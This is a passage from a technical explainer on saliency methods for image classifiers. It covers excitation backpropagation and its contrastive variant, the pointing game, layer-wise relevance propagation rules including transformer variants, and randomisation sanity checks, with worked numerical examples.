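| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.158 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.474 | 0.296 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.384 | 0.325 |

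Extremal perturbation beat the gradient map on all four networks, even though Møller and colleagues ran it for only one area, 10 per cent of the image. A single mask barely ranks the pixels it keeps, so the scores probably understate what masks of several areas could achieve. Ra-NEM, on the other hand, was trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures. Zhang and McMillan show that optimising insertion directly can reach high scores through internal features that the network did not use for the original picture.

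Ra-NEM's speed advantage is clearer. It took 0.004 seconds per picture on average, while extremal perturbation took 4.67. Training Ra-NEM for the ResNet-50 took 700 seconds, but it would save enough time to make up for that after about 210 pictures. Once trained, however, it never tests its map on the picture it is explaining. Møller and colleagues think this is why it sometimes highlights the wrong area and why it came only fifth on VGG16.

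## Excitation backpropagation

Excitation backpropagation follows the class score back through the active neurons that contributed to it, and works out what share came from each part of the picture. It doesn't hide anything or measure a change in the score. It takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, roughly the computation a gradient map needs, whereas finding a mask for one picture can take thousands of passes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed it mainly to locate objects using networks trained with only class labels (*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, 2016).

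### From a single winner to a probability

The idea comes from Selective Tuning, a model of human visual attention that Tsotsos and colleagues published in 1995. The model assumes a pyramid of neurons, in which those near the top respond to larger parts of the scene. Signals travel up the pyramid. A winner-take-all process then works back down from a chosen neuron at the top, keeping the most relevant neurons in each layer and suppressing the others. The resulting map is binary, since each neuron either wins or loses.

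Zhang and colleagues replaced the hard winner with a random choice. Imagine a walk that starts at the output neuron for "elephant" and moves down one layer at a time. From neuron $i$ it moves to an input neuron $j$ with probability

$$P(j\mid i) = \frac{a_j\,w_{ji}^+}{\sum_k a_k\,w_{ki}^+}, \qquad w^+=\max(w,0),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to $i$. An input is therefore a likely next step if it is both active and strongly connected to the neuron above. The walk never follows a negative weight, and it stops early if a neuron has no positive input at all.

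The marginal winning probability, or MWP, of a neuron is the chance that the walk passes through it. The walk can arrive from any neuron in the layer above, so

$$P(j) = \sum_i P(j\mid i)\,P(i).$$

The chosen class starts with a probability of 1, and applying this sum layer by layer gives the exact MWP of every neuron without simulating any walks. To make a heat map, the program adds up the MWPs of all channels at each position in a chosen layer.

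The values in each layer add up to 1 as long as no walk stops early. Gradient values need not have a constant sum, because ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the raw weights, positive and negative, which can make the values grow or shrink from layer to layer. At a ReLU, the gradient depends on whether a neuron is on, but not on how active it is.

The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that no activation is negative, which ReLUs guarantee. A negative activation could produce a negative probability. The second is that each neuron detects some visual feature and becomes more active the more confidently it detects it. If a neuron instead signalled a feature by becoming less active, the walk would be less likely to reach it when the feature was present. Zhang and colleagues base the second assumption on earlier studies of what neurons respond to, so it is an empirical generalisation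 that may not hold for a particular neuron.

The first assumption, that activations are non-negative, fails at the pixels because subtracting the dataset mean makes many of their values negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the walk at a layer above. For an activation function with a negative lower limit, such as tanh with its limit of −1, they add the absolute value of that limit to every activation. This makes the probabilities valid, but it also gives a share of the credit to neurons with an activation of zero.

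### The calculation for one layer

Let $A$ hold the activations of the lower layer, $P_{\text{above}}$ the MWPs of the upper layer, and $W$ the weights between them, with one row for each lower neuron. For a convolutional layer, the program takes five steps:

1. Set all negative weights to zero, which gives $W^+$.
2. Run the layer forwards with these weights, $X = (W^+)^{\top}A$, to find the total positive input to each upper neuron.
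3. Divide the upper MWPs by these totals, $Y = P_{\text{above}} \oslash X$.
4. Send the result backwards through the same weights, $Z = W^+Y$.
5. Multiply by the lower activations, $P_{\text{below}} = A\odot Z$.

The symbols $\oslash$ and $\odot$ mean entry-by-entry division and multiplication. Step 2 is an ordinary forward operation and step 4 is an ordinary backward operation. These two steps take most of the time, so a layer takes about twice as long as in normal backpropagation. Stopping at an intermediate layer saves some of that time.

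Fully connected and average-pooling layers use the same five steps. A ReLU has only one input, so it passes its probability down unchanged. An inactive ReLU has no probability to pass down, because step 5 multiplies its share by zero. Max-pooling sends the whole probability to the position that supplied the largest number. Both rules match ordinary backpropagation, so max-pooling could in principle leave the same kind of checkerboard as in a gradient map.

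### Subtracting the map for "not that class"

Many of these experiments use GoogleNet, a convolutional network from 2014. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its MWP map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Presumably some of the neurons that support "elephant" respond to large animals in general. Zhang and colleagues remove this shared evidence by subtracting a second map, which takes little extra computation because the calculation is linear.

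To see why, write the step probabilities between successive layers as matrices $P_1, P_2,\dots$ and the starting probabilities over the classes as a row vector $P_0$. The MWPs at the chosen layer are

$$C = P_0\,P_1\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}.$$

The matrices depend on the weights and the activations for this picture, but not on $P_0$. Adding or subtracting two starting vectors therefore adds or subtracts their maps, and a single backward pass can compute the map for any combination of them.

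Now imagine an extra output neuron for "not elephant", whose input weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. Its walk takes its first step along exactly the connections that the "elephant" walk can't use. If $\bar P_1$ holds the probabilities of that first step, the difference between the two maps is

$$C-\bar C = P_0\,(P_1-\bar P_1)\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}.$$

The program does the subtraction one layer below the output and passes the difference down through the network. At the end, it sets negative values to zero to produce the contrastive map, or c-MWP. If neither walk stops early, each map adds up to 1, so their difference adds up to 0 and has some positive values unless the two maps are identical.

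The same technique doesn't work for a gradient map. The derivatives for "not elephant" are those for "elephant" with the signs reversed, so taking absolute values makes the two maps identical, and subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere.

### A network with three pixels

A small network shows how the maps differ. Let

$$h_1 = x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2 = x_2+x_3,\qquad S = 2h_1-h_2,$$

with all three pixels equal to 1. Then $h_1=h_2=2$ and the score is 2. Hiding $x_1$ lowers $h_1$ by 1 and the score by 2. Hiding $x_2$ lowers both hidden neurons by 1, which takes 2 off the score and adds 1 back. Hiding $x_3$ raises the score by 1. The network is linear here, so the signed gradient gives the same numbers.

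For the MWP map, the walk goes from $S$ to $h_1$, the only input to $S$ with a positive weight, and then to $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The walk for "not this class" goes to $h_2$ and then to $x_2$ or $x_3$, which gives $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting the second map from the first gives $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and setting the negative value to zero gives the c-MWP map, $(0.5, 0, 0)$.

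| Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion with zero | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| MWP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c-MWP | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each map leaves something out. The gradient and occlusion give only the net effect of $x_2$, so they don't show that it works both for and against the class. The usual gradient map also drops the signs, which makes $x_3$ look as important as $x_2$. MWP ignores $h_2$, so it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same value, although hiding $x_1$ lowers the score twice as much. For the same reason, it gives $x_3$ zero, as it would a pixel with no connection to the network. c-MWP gives zero to both $x_2$ and $x_3$, although hiding $x_2$ would lower the score and hiding $x_3$ would raise it.

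Both excitation maps can mark evidence that counts against the class. If the score is changed to $S = h_1-2h_2$, hiding the pixels one at a time gives drops of 1, −1 and −2, so $x_2$ counts against the class on balance. The MWP map still gives $x_2$ 0.5, and neither excitation map changes, because each walk still has only one way to start. Fong and Vedaldi's truck may be a real example, since blurring the bumper that the contrastive map highlighted raised the probability of "truck".

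On the other hand, excitation can find evidence that the gradient and single occlusion both miss. Take $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ again, with all inputs equal to 1 and an irrelevant $x_3$, and build it from two ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The walk follows the first ReLU, giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ half the credit each and $x_3$ none. But the c-MWP map is blank, because the walk for "not this class" reaches the same two pixels with the same probabilities. The MWP map also depends on how the network is built. The function can be rewritten as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, which gives the same outputs for these non-negative inputs. In this version, the output neuron has no positive weight to follow, so the MWP map is blank too. Occlusion gives the same map for both versions because it uses only the outputs.

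### The pointing game

To test their maps, Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game. The tester names a class that is present in the picture, makes the heat map for it and finds the map's highest point. If that point lies on any marked object of the class, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. The accuracy for a class is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}},$$

and the final figure is the average over all classes. The game doesn't require a map to cover the whole object. Nor does it matter whether the network would have classified the picture correctly.

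They used 4,952 test pictures from PASCAL VOC07, which has boxes around the objects, and 40,137 pictures from COCO, which has outlines. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, which made the game fairer to coarse maps. They also reported results on a difficult subset, because pointing is easy when one object fills the picture. In this subset, the named class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

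The table gives their percentage accuracies for GoogleNet. Deconvolution is the other visualisation method in Zeiler and Fergus's paper. Class activation mapping (CAM) is a predecessor of Grad-CAM that works only on certain architectures, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is closely related to excitation backpropagation.

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
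|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| MWP | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| c-MWP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

MWP did no better than the gradient on VOC07 and only slightly better on COCO, so replacing derivatives with probabilities gained almost nothing by itself. Nearly all the improvement came from the contrast. Its size also depended on the network. On CNN-S, a shallower network, c-MWP scored 78.7 per cent on the full VOC07 set and the gradient 78.6. (Fong and colleagues ran the game again in 2019 with more methods.)

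Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5 per cent on VOC07, which leaves little room for the methods to differ on the full set. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a fixed blob, the same for every image, gets close to the top score on datasets of large, centred objects.

Some of the maps counted as misses may have been faithful to the network. Zhang and colleagues show a "sink" map that peaks on the tap and a "skis" map that peaks on the ski poles, and count both as failures. D-RISE's masks later showed the same two pairings in object detectors, so networks probably use taps to recognise sinks.

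In a larger experiment that produced a similar case, the team trained GoogleNet to predict about 18,000 tags from some six million stock photographs. For one family photograph, the "couple" map covered the two adults, while the "father" map was brightest on the child. Zhang and colleagues infer that the network's "father" output depends strongly on a child being present. They also used the maps to find the image regions that caption phrases refer to in the Flickr30k Entities dataset. The right region was among the top five candidates 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a method trained directly on that dataset with the same candidate boxes.

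### Why the normalisation matters

The contrastive map depends on dividing by the total positive input in every layer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the division and sent the contrastive signal down as before, accuracy on the difficult VOC07 subset fell from 72.3 to 41.6 per cent, slightly below the 42.6 per cent for pointing at the centre. When they instead computed the two unnormalised maps separately, scaled each to the same total and then subtracted, accuracy recovered only to 58.1 per cent.

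In the three-pixel network, leaving out the division gives a signal of 4 at $h_1$ and −2 at $h_2$, and so $(4, 2, -2)$ at the pixels, which is twice the gradient. The evidence at $x_2$ no longer cancels, because the signal for the class is stronger than the signal against it. With the division, the two signals have the same total in every layer.

Contrast can also help other methods that discard negative signals. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted normalised maps, deconvolution's score on the difficult subset rose from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent, though this required two backward passes. CAM's score stayed at 61.9 per cent because its map for "not that class" is the original map with the signs reversed, so subtracting it doubles every value and leaves the highest point in the same place.

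### Drawing a box around the whole object

The ranking reversed when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture. Zhang and colleagues kept the pixels whose values exceeded a multiple of the map's average, drew the tightest box around them, and counted an error if the overlap with the correct box was less than half of the total area the two boxes covered. They tuned the multiple for each method on separate pictures.

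| Method | Box error |
|---|---|
| MWP | 38.7% |
| Gradient | 41.6% |
| Deconvolution | 41.6% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
| c-MWP | 57.0% |
| LRP | 57.8% |

A good box requires a map that covers the whole object, while the pointing game requires only one good point. The contrastive subtraction removes parts of the object that support "elephant" and "not elephant" about equally, often leaving only the most distinctive part. In the three-pixel network, it reduces the marked area from two pixels to one. The boxes from c-MWP were poor even at the best threshold, zero, which keeps every positive pixel.

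MWP's 38.7 per cent is weak in absolute terms, about as good as a box around the whole picture in Agarwal and Nguyen's comparison. The two tests, which measure localisation rather than faithfulness, mostly show that MWP and c-MWP suit different jobs.

### Choosing a layer

The backward pass can stop at any layer, and that layer's grid sets the resolution of the map. For GoogleNet, Zhang and colleagues compared layers whose grids were 56, 14 and 7 positions across the shorter side. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each score covers a block 4, 16 or 32 pixels wide. For the main tests, they chose a layer between those with 56 and 14 positions, based on results on a separate set of pictures.

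The accuracy of c-MWP hardly differed between the two finer grids and fell slightly at the coarsest. The gradient failed completely at the coarsest grid because GoogleNet averages each of its last feature maps over all positions before it computes the class scores. A small change therefore has the same effect at every position, so the derivative is the same across the grid. Excitation backpropagation multiplies by the activation at each position, which restores the location information. Grad-CAM also gets its location information from activations.

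*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that the maps become less sensitive to the chosen class as the signal passes through more layers, which is one reason the finest grid isn't necessarily the best choice.

### The same rule in layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues had published layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It divides the class score among the pixels so that the shares, called relevance, add up to the score. This property, conservation, should hold at every layer. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give one of its main rules:

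$$R_j=\sum_i\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{ji})^+}{\sum_k(a_kw_{ki})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{ji})^-}{\sum_k(a_kw_{ki})^-}\right)R_i,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ and $(\cdot)^-$ are the positive and negative parts. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the second term disappears. If no activation is negative, what remains is exactly the rule of excitation backpropagation. The only difference is the starting value, since LRP starts from the class score and the random walk from 1, so one map is a multiple of the other. Researchers call this the z-plus rule.

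The LRP maps in the 2016 tests scored well below MWP, although the two methods are closely related. This may be partly because the LRP maps went down to the pixels, while MWP stopped at an intermediate layer. The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also matters. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ worked well on one fairly shallow network, but the z-plus rule was more stable on GoogleNet.

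The z-plus rule also has a justification that makes no mention of attention or random walks. Take a neuron with a positive value $z$, and turn down all the inputs that have positive weights by the same fraction $t$ until the neuron switches off. Their total contribution is $\sum_k a_kw_k^+$, so this happens at $t = z/\sum_k a_kw_k^+$. Input $j$ accounts for

$$t\,a_jw_j^+ = \frac{a_jw_j^+}{\sum_k a_kw_k^+}\,z$$

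of the fall, which is the share that the z-plus rule gives it. The method is called deep Taylor decomposition. It makes excitation backpropagation look a little like occlusion, because it considers a large change and not a tiny one. But every neuron has its own imagined change, and in general there is no single altered picture that would produce them all. Running the network on an altered picture therefore can't check the map directly, as it can for a mask.

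Samek and colleagues use a photograph of a scooter as an example. The gradient is large even on the empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would raise the score, but LRP gives the street little relevance.

Most current work uses neither plain z-plus nor the basic LRP rule, which keeps all the weights as they are and, in a ReLU network, gives the same result as gradient times input. The gamma rule lies between them. It replaces each weight $w$ with $w+\gamma w^+$, which makes positive weights count for more. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out that it turns into the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. For the three-pixel network, with relevance as a fraction of the score, the change looks like this:

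| $\gamma$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient times input) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| infinite (MWP) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A larger $\gamma$ reduces noise but also suppresses the evidence against the class.

### Transformers

Vision transformers violate the assumptions behind excitation backpropagation in several places. They mostly use GELUs instead of ReLUs, and GELUs can output slightly negative values. Shifting the activations up by about 0.17 would make them non-negative, but it would also give credit to inactive neurons. Layer normalisation is a bigger problem. It subtracts the average from the numbers that describe each token and rescales them, so many of the inputs to the next layer are strongly negative.

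Attention layers have no fixed weights for a walk to follow. For each token, the layer compares a list of numbers called a query with the keys of all the tokens, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights $A$. The output is the average of the tokens' values $V$ with these weights:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad O=AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Both factors in $AV$ depend on the picture, so it isn't obvious how to share the credit between them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) names attention and layer normalisation as the two steps that break conservation.

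Researchers now mostly use one of two sets of LRP rules. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that this ignores how the network decided which tokens to attend to. Their method gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. The first half then goes back through the softmax by the rule

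$$R_i^{\text{in}} = z_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is an input to the softmax and $s_i$ the corresponding output, and from there to the queries and keys.

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers in vision transformers | Gamma rule (originally the basic rule) | Gamma rule |
| GELU | Relevance passes through unchanged | The same |
| Layer normalisation | Relevance passes through unchanged | The same |
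| Product of attention weights and values | All to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax | No relevance enters | The rule above |

Achtibat and colleagues tested CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They removed parts of each picture, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. Gradient times input scored 0.80, and CP-LRP with the basic rule scored 2.53. Switching CP-LRP to the gamma rule, which gives positive weights extra influence in the linear layers, raised its score to 6.06. AttnLRP reached 6.19. On this network, the switch to the gamma rule mattered far more than the treatment of attention.

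AttnLRP's equal split makes its scores depend on the order of multiplication, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows with $2\times3\times4=24$. The three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2\times(3\times4)$. Occlusion gives all three the same score, because setting any one of them to zero lowers the product by 24. On a set of film-review sentences, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of removing each word, and AttnLRP's had a correlation of 0.22. On longer reviews the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. These tests used a language model, so the gap may be different for pictures.

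Work on images from 2026 tends to favor CP-LRP. Nishankar and colleagues chose it for transformers that merge patches or limit attention to small windows, with $\gamma=0.25$ in most layers. In their comparison, CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. They also warn that conservation can fail without any visible sign. If the relevance in a deep layer adds up to zero, the map still has a highest point, which can fall on the object and count as a hit in the pointing game.

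*Playing the Network Backward* extends the random walk by adding an opponent, who takes over whenever the path follows a negative weight. This recovers the whole family of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rules, with excitation backpropagation as the case without an opponent. On ViT-B/16, a tuned version placed 71.1 per cent of its map inside the object's outline, compared with 64.4 per cent for both AttnLRP and LRP with the gamma rule, and 41.1 per cent for the gradient. But the older LRP rules did better in pixel-removal tests, which suggests that their maps were more faithful to the network despite being less sharp.

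None of these methods needs a separate program for each rule. Arras, Puri and colleagues show in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that both CP-LRP and AttnLRP amount to gradient times input with a few derivatives changed during the backward pass. Multiplying by the input brings back an old weakness, because a black pixel coded as zero always gets zero relevance. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), which applies CP-LRP's attention rule to a recent vision transformer, avoids the problem by measuring each pixel from the picture's average colour instead of from black.

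## Randomising the network: do excitation maps change?

An edge detector outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network, and its output can look much like a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this comparison to show that people can't judge by eye whether a map depends on the network. To check this directly, the paper proposed the parameter randomisation test, which compares a heat map from the trained network with one made for the same picture and class after some of the trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Randomising the later layers changes the network's answers, so a map that explains those answers should change too.

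The cascading version of the test randomised the layer nearest the output first, then also the one below it, and so on down to the input. The independent version randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each ReLU, did not. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps the same even when the early layers were random. In their own run, these maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was random.

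Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass this test depends on whether one compares signed or absolute values. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, probably because both methods multiply by the input picture. However, randomising the layers disrupted the signs of the scores, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

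### One map for a cat and a spaniel

Sixt and colleagues applied the test to a larger group of methods that change the rule for the backward pass. They used a six-layer CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, with 200 validation pictures. They measured the similarity between maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of two images patch by patch and equals 1 if the images are identical. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, so they also compared the inverted map and took the higher similarity.

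A second test left the network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that failed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, VGG16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical under the rule that excitation backpropagation shares with LRP.

| Method | What its backward pass does | Result |
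|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation, LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, deep Taylor decomposition | Follows positive contributions only | Failed |
| LRP with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ | Gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones | Failed |
| PatternAttribution | Multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal in its input | Failed |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Discards negative or weak signals | Failed |
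| DeepLIFT | Tracks differences from a reference picture | Passed |
| Basic LRP rule | Amounts to gradient times input | Passed |

To find out where the class information disappears, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the signal at a late layer with a random vector, sent it down through the network as usual, and repeated this with a different random vector. At each layer they measured the cosine of the angle between the two signals. A cosine of 1 means that the signals point in the same direction, so they differ at most in scale. With five random vectors for each of the 200 pictures, every method that failed reached a cosine of at least 0.99, apart from some unusual settings of LRP. For the positive-weights rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

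### Why the classes converge

Excitation backpropagation moves credit down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix of step probabilities, none of which is negative. Imagine a network with two units in each layer, where every step uses the same matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column shows that 70 per cent of the first unit's credit goes to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second. The second column shows where the second unit's credit goes. Suppose one class starts with all its credit at the first unit, $(1,0)$, and another with all of it at the second, $(0,1)$.

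| Layers passed | First class's map | Second class's map | Gap at each unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.838 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| 10 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) | 0.000006 | 1.000 |

Every layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, and both maps approach $(4/7,\,3/7)$. Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens to products of non-negative matrices in general, under certain conditions. The product tends to a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, and for any starting vector $v$,

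$$(c\gamma^{\top})\,v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c.$$

The class affects only the number $\gamma^{\top}v$, which scales the whole map, and most plotting programs remove the scale. The shared map $c$ still depends on the picture, because the step probabilities depend on the activations the picture produces. It can therefore outline the objects clearly and look like a good explanation of whichever class is chosen.

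The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Each new column combines the old ones with non-negative coefficients, so it lies between them and the angle can't grow. The angle shrinks to zero if the matrices have bounded size and converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. The identity matrix, with columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, shows why right angles must be excluded. It passes each class's credit down unchanged, so the two maps stay completely different however many layers there are.

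A theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't show how close a 16-layer network comes to the limit, so Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly. Units that draw on separate parts of the layer below have no non-zero entries in common, so their non-negative columns are at right angles. With 1-by-1 filters, credit stays at its position, so the channels at each position converge with one another but the positions remain separate. With 3-by-3 filters, credit spreads by one position per layer in each direction. Credit from opposite corners can therefore meet after three layers on a 7-by-7 grid, but needs 28 layers on a 56-by-56 grid. The last stage of ResNet-50 works on a 7-by-7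 grid, where Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole picture.

### Negative signals prevent it

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) compares each activation with its value for a reference picture, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but they can mix because a negative contribution becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and left the rest of the rule the same, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. This is strong evidence that the mixing keeps the maps from converging.

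The gradient also avoids this convergence, because the weight matrices in its backward pass contain both positive and negative values. Methods that average gradients, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, avoid it too, as does Grad-CAM. Occlusion, RISE and LIME treat the network as a black box, so they have no chain of matrices that could converge.

LRP with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, which gives negative relevance a larger share, converged less on VGG16 than LRP with the usual settings, but its maps were noisier. On ResNet-50, it still converged considerably.

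### Does the contrastive map avoid the problem?

The contrastive version, c-MWP, subtracts the map for "not this class" one layer below the output. In the two-unit example, let the second class stand for "not the first". The difference between the two classes' maps starts at $(1,-1)$ and shrinks to $(0.3,-0.3)$, then $(0.09,-0.09)$ and $(0.027,-0.027)$. After the program sets negative values to zero and rescales the colours, the first class's map marks only the first unit, and reversing the subtraction gives a map that marks only the second. These contrastive maps remain distinct at any depth, although the plain maps are almost the same after three layers. The normalisation gives both walks the same total, so the part that all classes share cancels exactly.

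Sixt and colleagues accept that the contrast makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they argue that it does not stop the convergence below the last layer, and that the maps would become insensitive again with more fully connected layers. The two-unit example is too simple to show this, because with two units a difference that adds up to zero can only point in one of two opposite directions. With many units and a long chain of similar layers, the differences would usually converge towards one pattern or its negative, leaving very few distinct maps for a thousand classes.

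This criticism is compatible with c-MWP's lead in Zhang and colleagues' pointing game, which scores only the highest point on each map. In GoogleNet, the contrast takes place at the single fully connected layer. The convolutions below it keep distant positions separate for many layers, so the contrast can direct credit to the elephant and away from the zebra, even if the fine detail within the elephant's outline would be much the same for another class.

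An experiment with a related method supports this reading. Some researchers use the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers, where that rule doesn't converge, and an $\alpha$–$\beta$ rule in the convolutions. With this combination, randomising VGG16's weights changed the maps, but mainly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer. The later layers could no longer change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't prevent convergence across the picture. So a c-MWP map is better evidence about which object supported a class than about which part of the object did.

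### How noise can pass the test

A method can also pass the randomisation test for a bad reason. In Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, the first objection concerns SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero. A program that drew random pixels without running the network would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from noise.

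The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. Skip connections also carry activations past a randomised layer, and if the network barely changes, a faithful map should look much the same. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map barely changed.

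Strong activations also tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of inputs, one group ten times as strong as the other, through random weights that average zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. The bright areas of a map can stay bright after randomisation because they still have the largest effect on the output.

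Binder and colleagues noticed these problems because two kinds of test disagreed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomise the weights, but better in tests that alter the picture and measure the output. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map, but that the similarity score shouldn't be used to rank the methods. They also describe a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if the attributions keep their signs.

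These objections weaken the case against the positive-weights rule less. Noise can make two maps look less alike, so it doesn't explain why the maps for a cat and a spaniel look the same. That comparison used the trained network, so the similarity can't be left over from before a randomisation. The cosine measure doesn't require random weights or SSIM.

### When the random network is right

If a picture has one centred object, a trained network and a random one might both produce a map of that object, and both maps could be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the right map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it. In one task, they split the classes into two groups, placed a small photograph from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify only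 the object from the first group. The trained network's guided backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both photographs. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference between the two networks.

Guided backpropagation passes the test on these tasks, so its earlier failure was at least partly due to the choice of pictures. But the evidence consists of example maps, and a method that separates these two photographs could still miss finer differences between classes. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones. They did not test excitation backpropagation.

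### Revised tests

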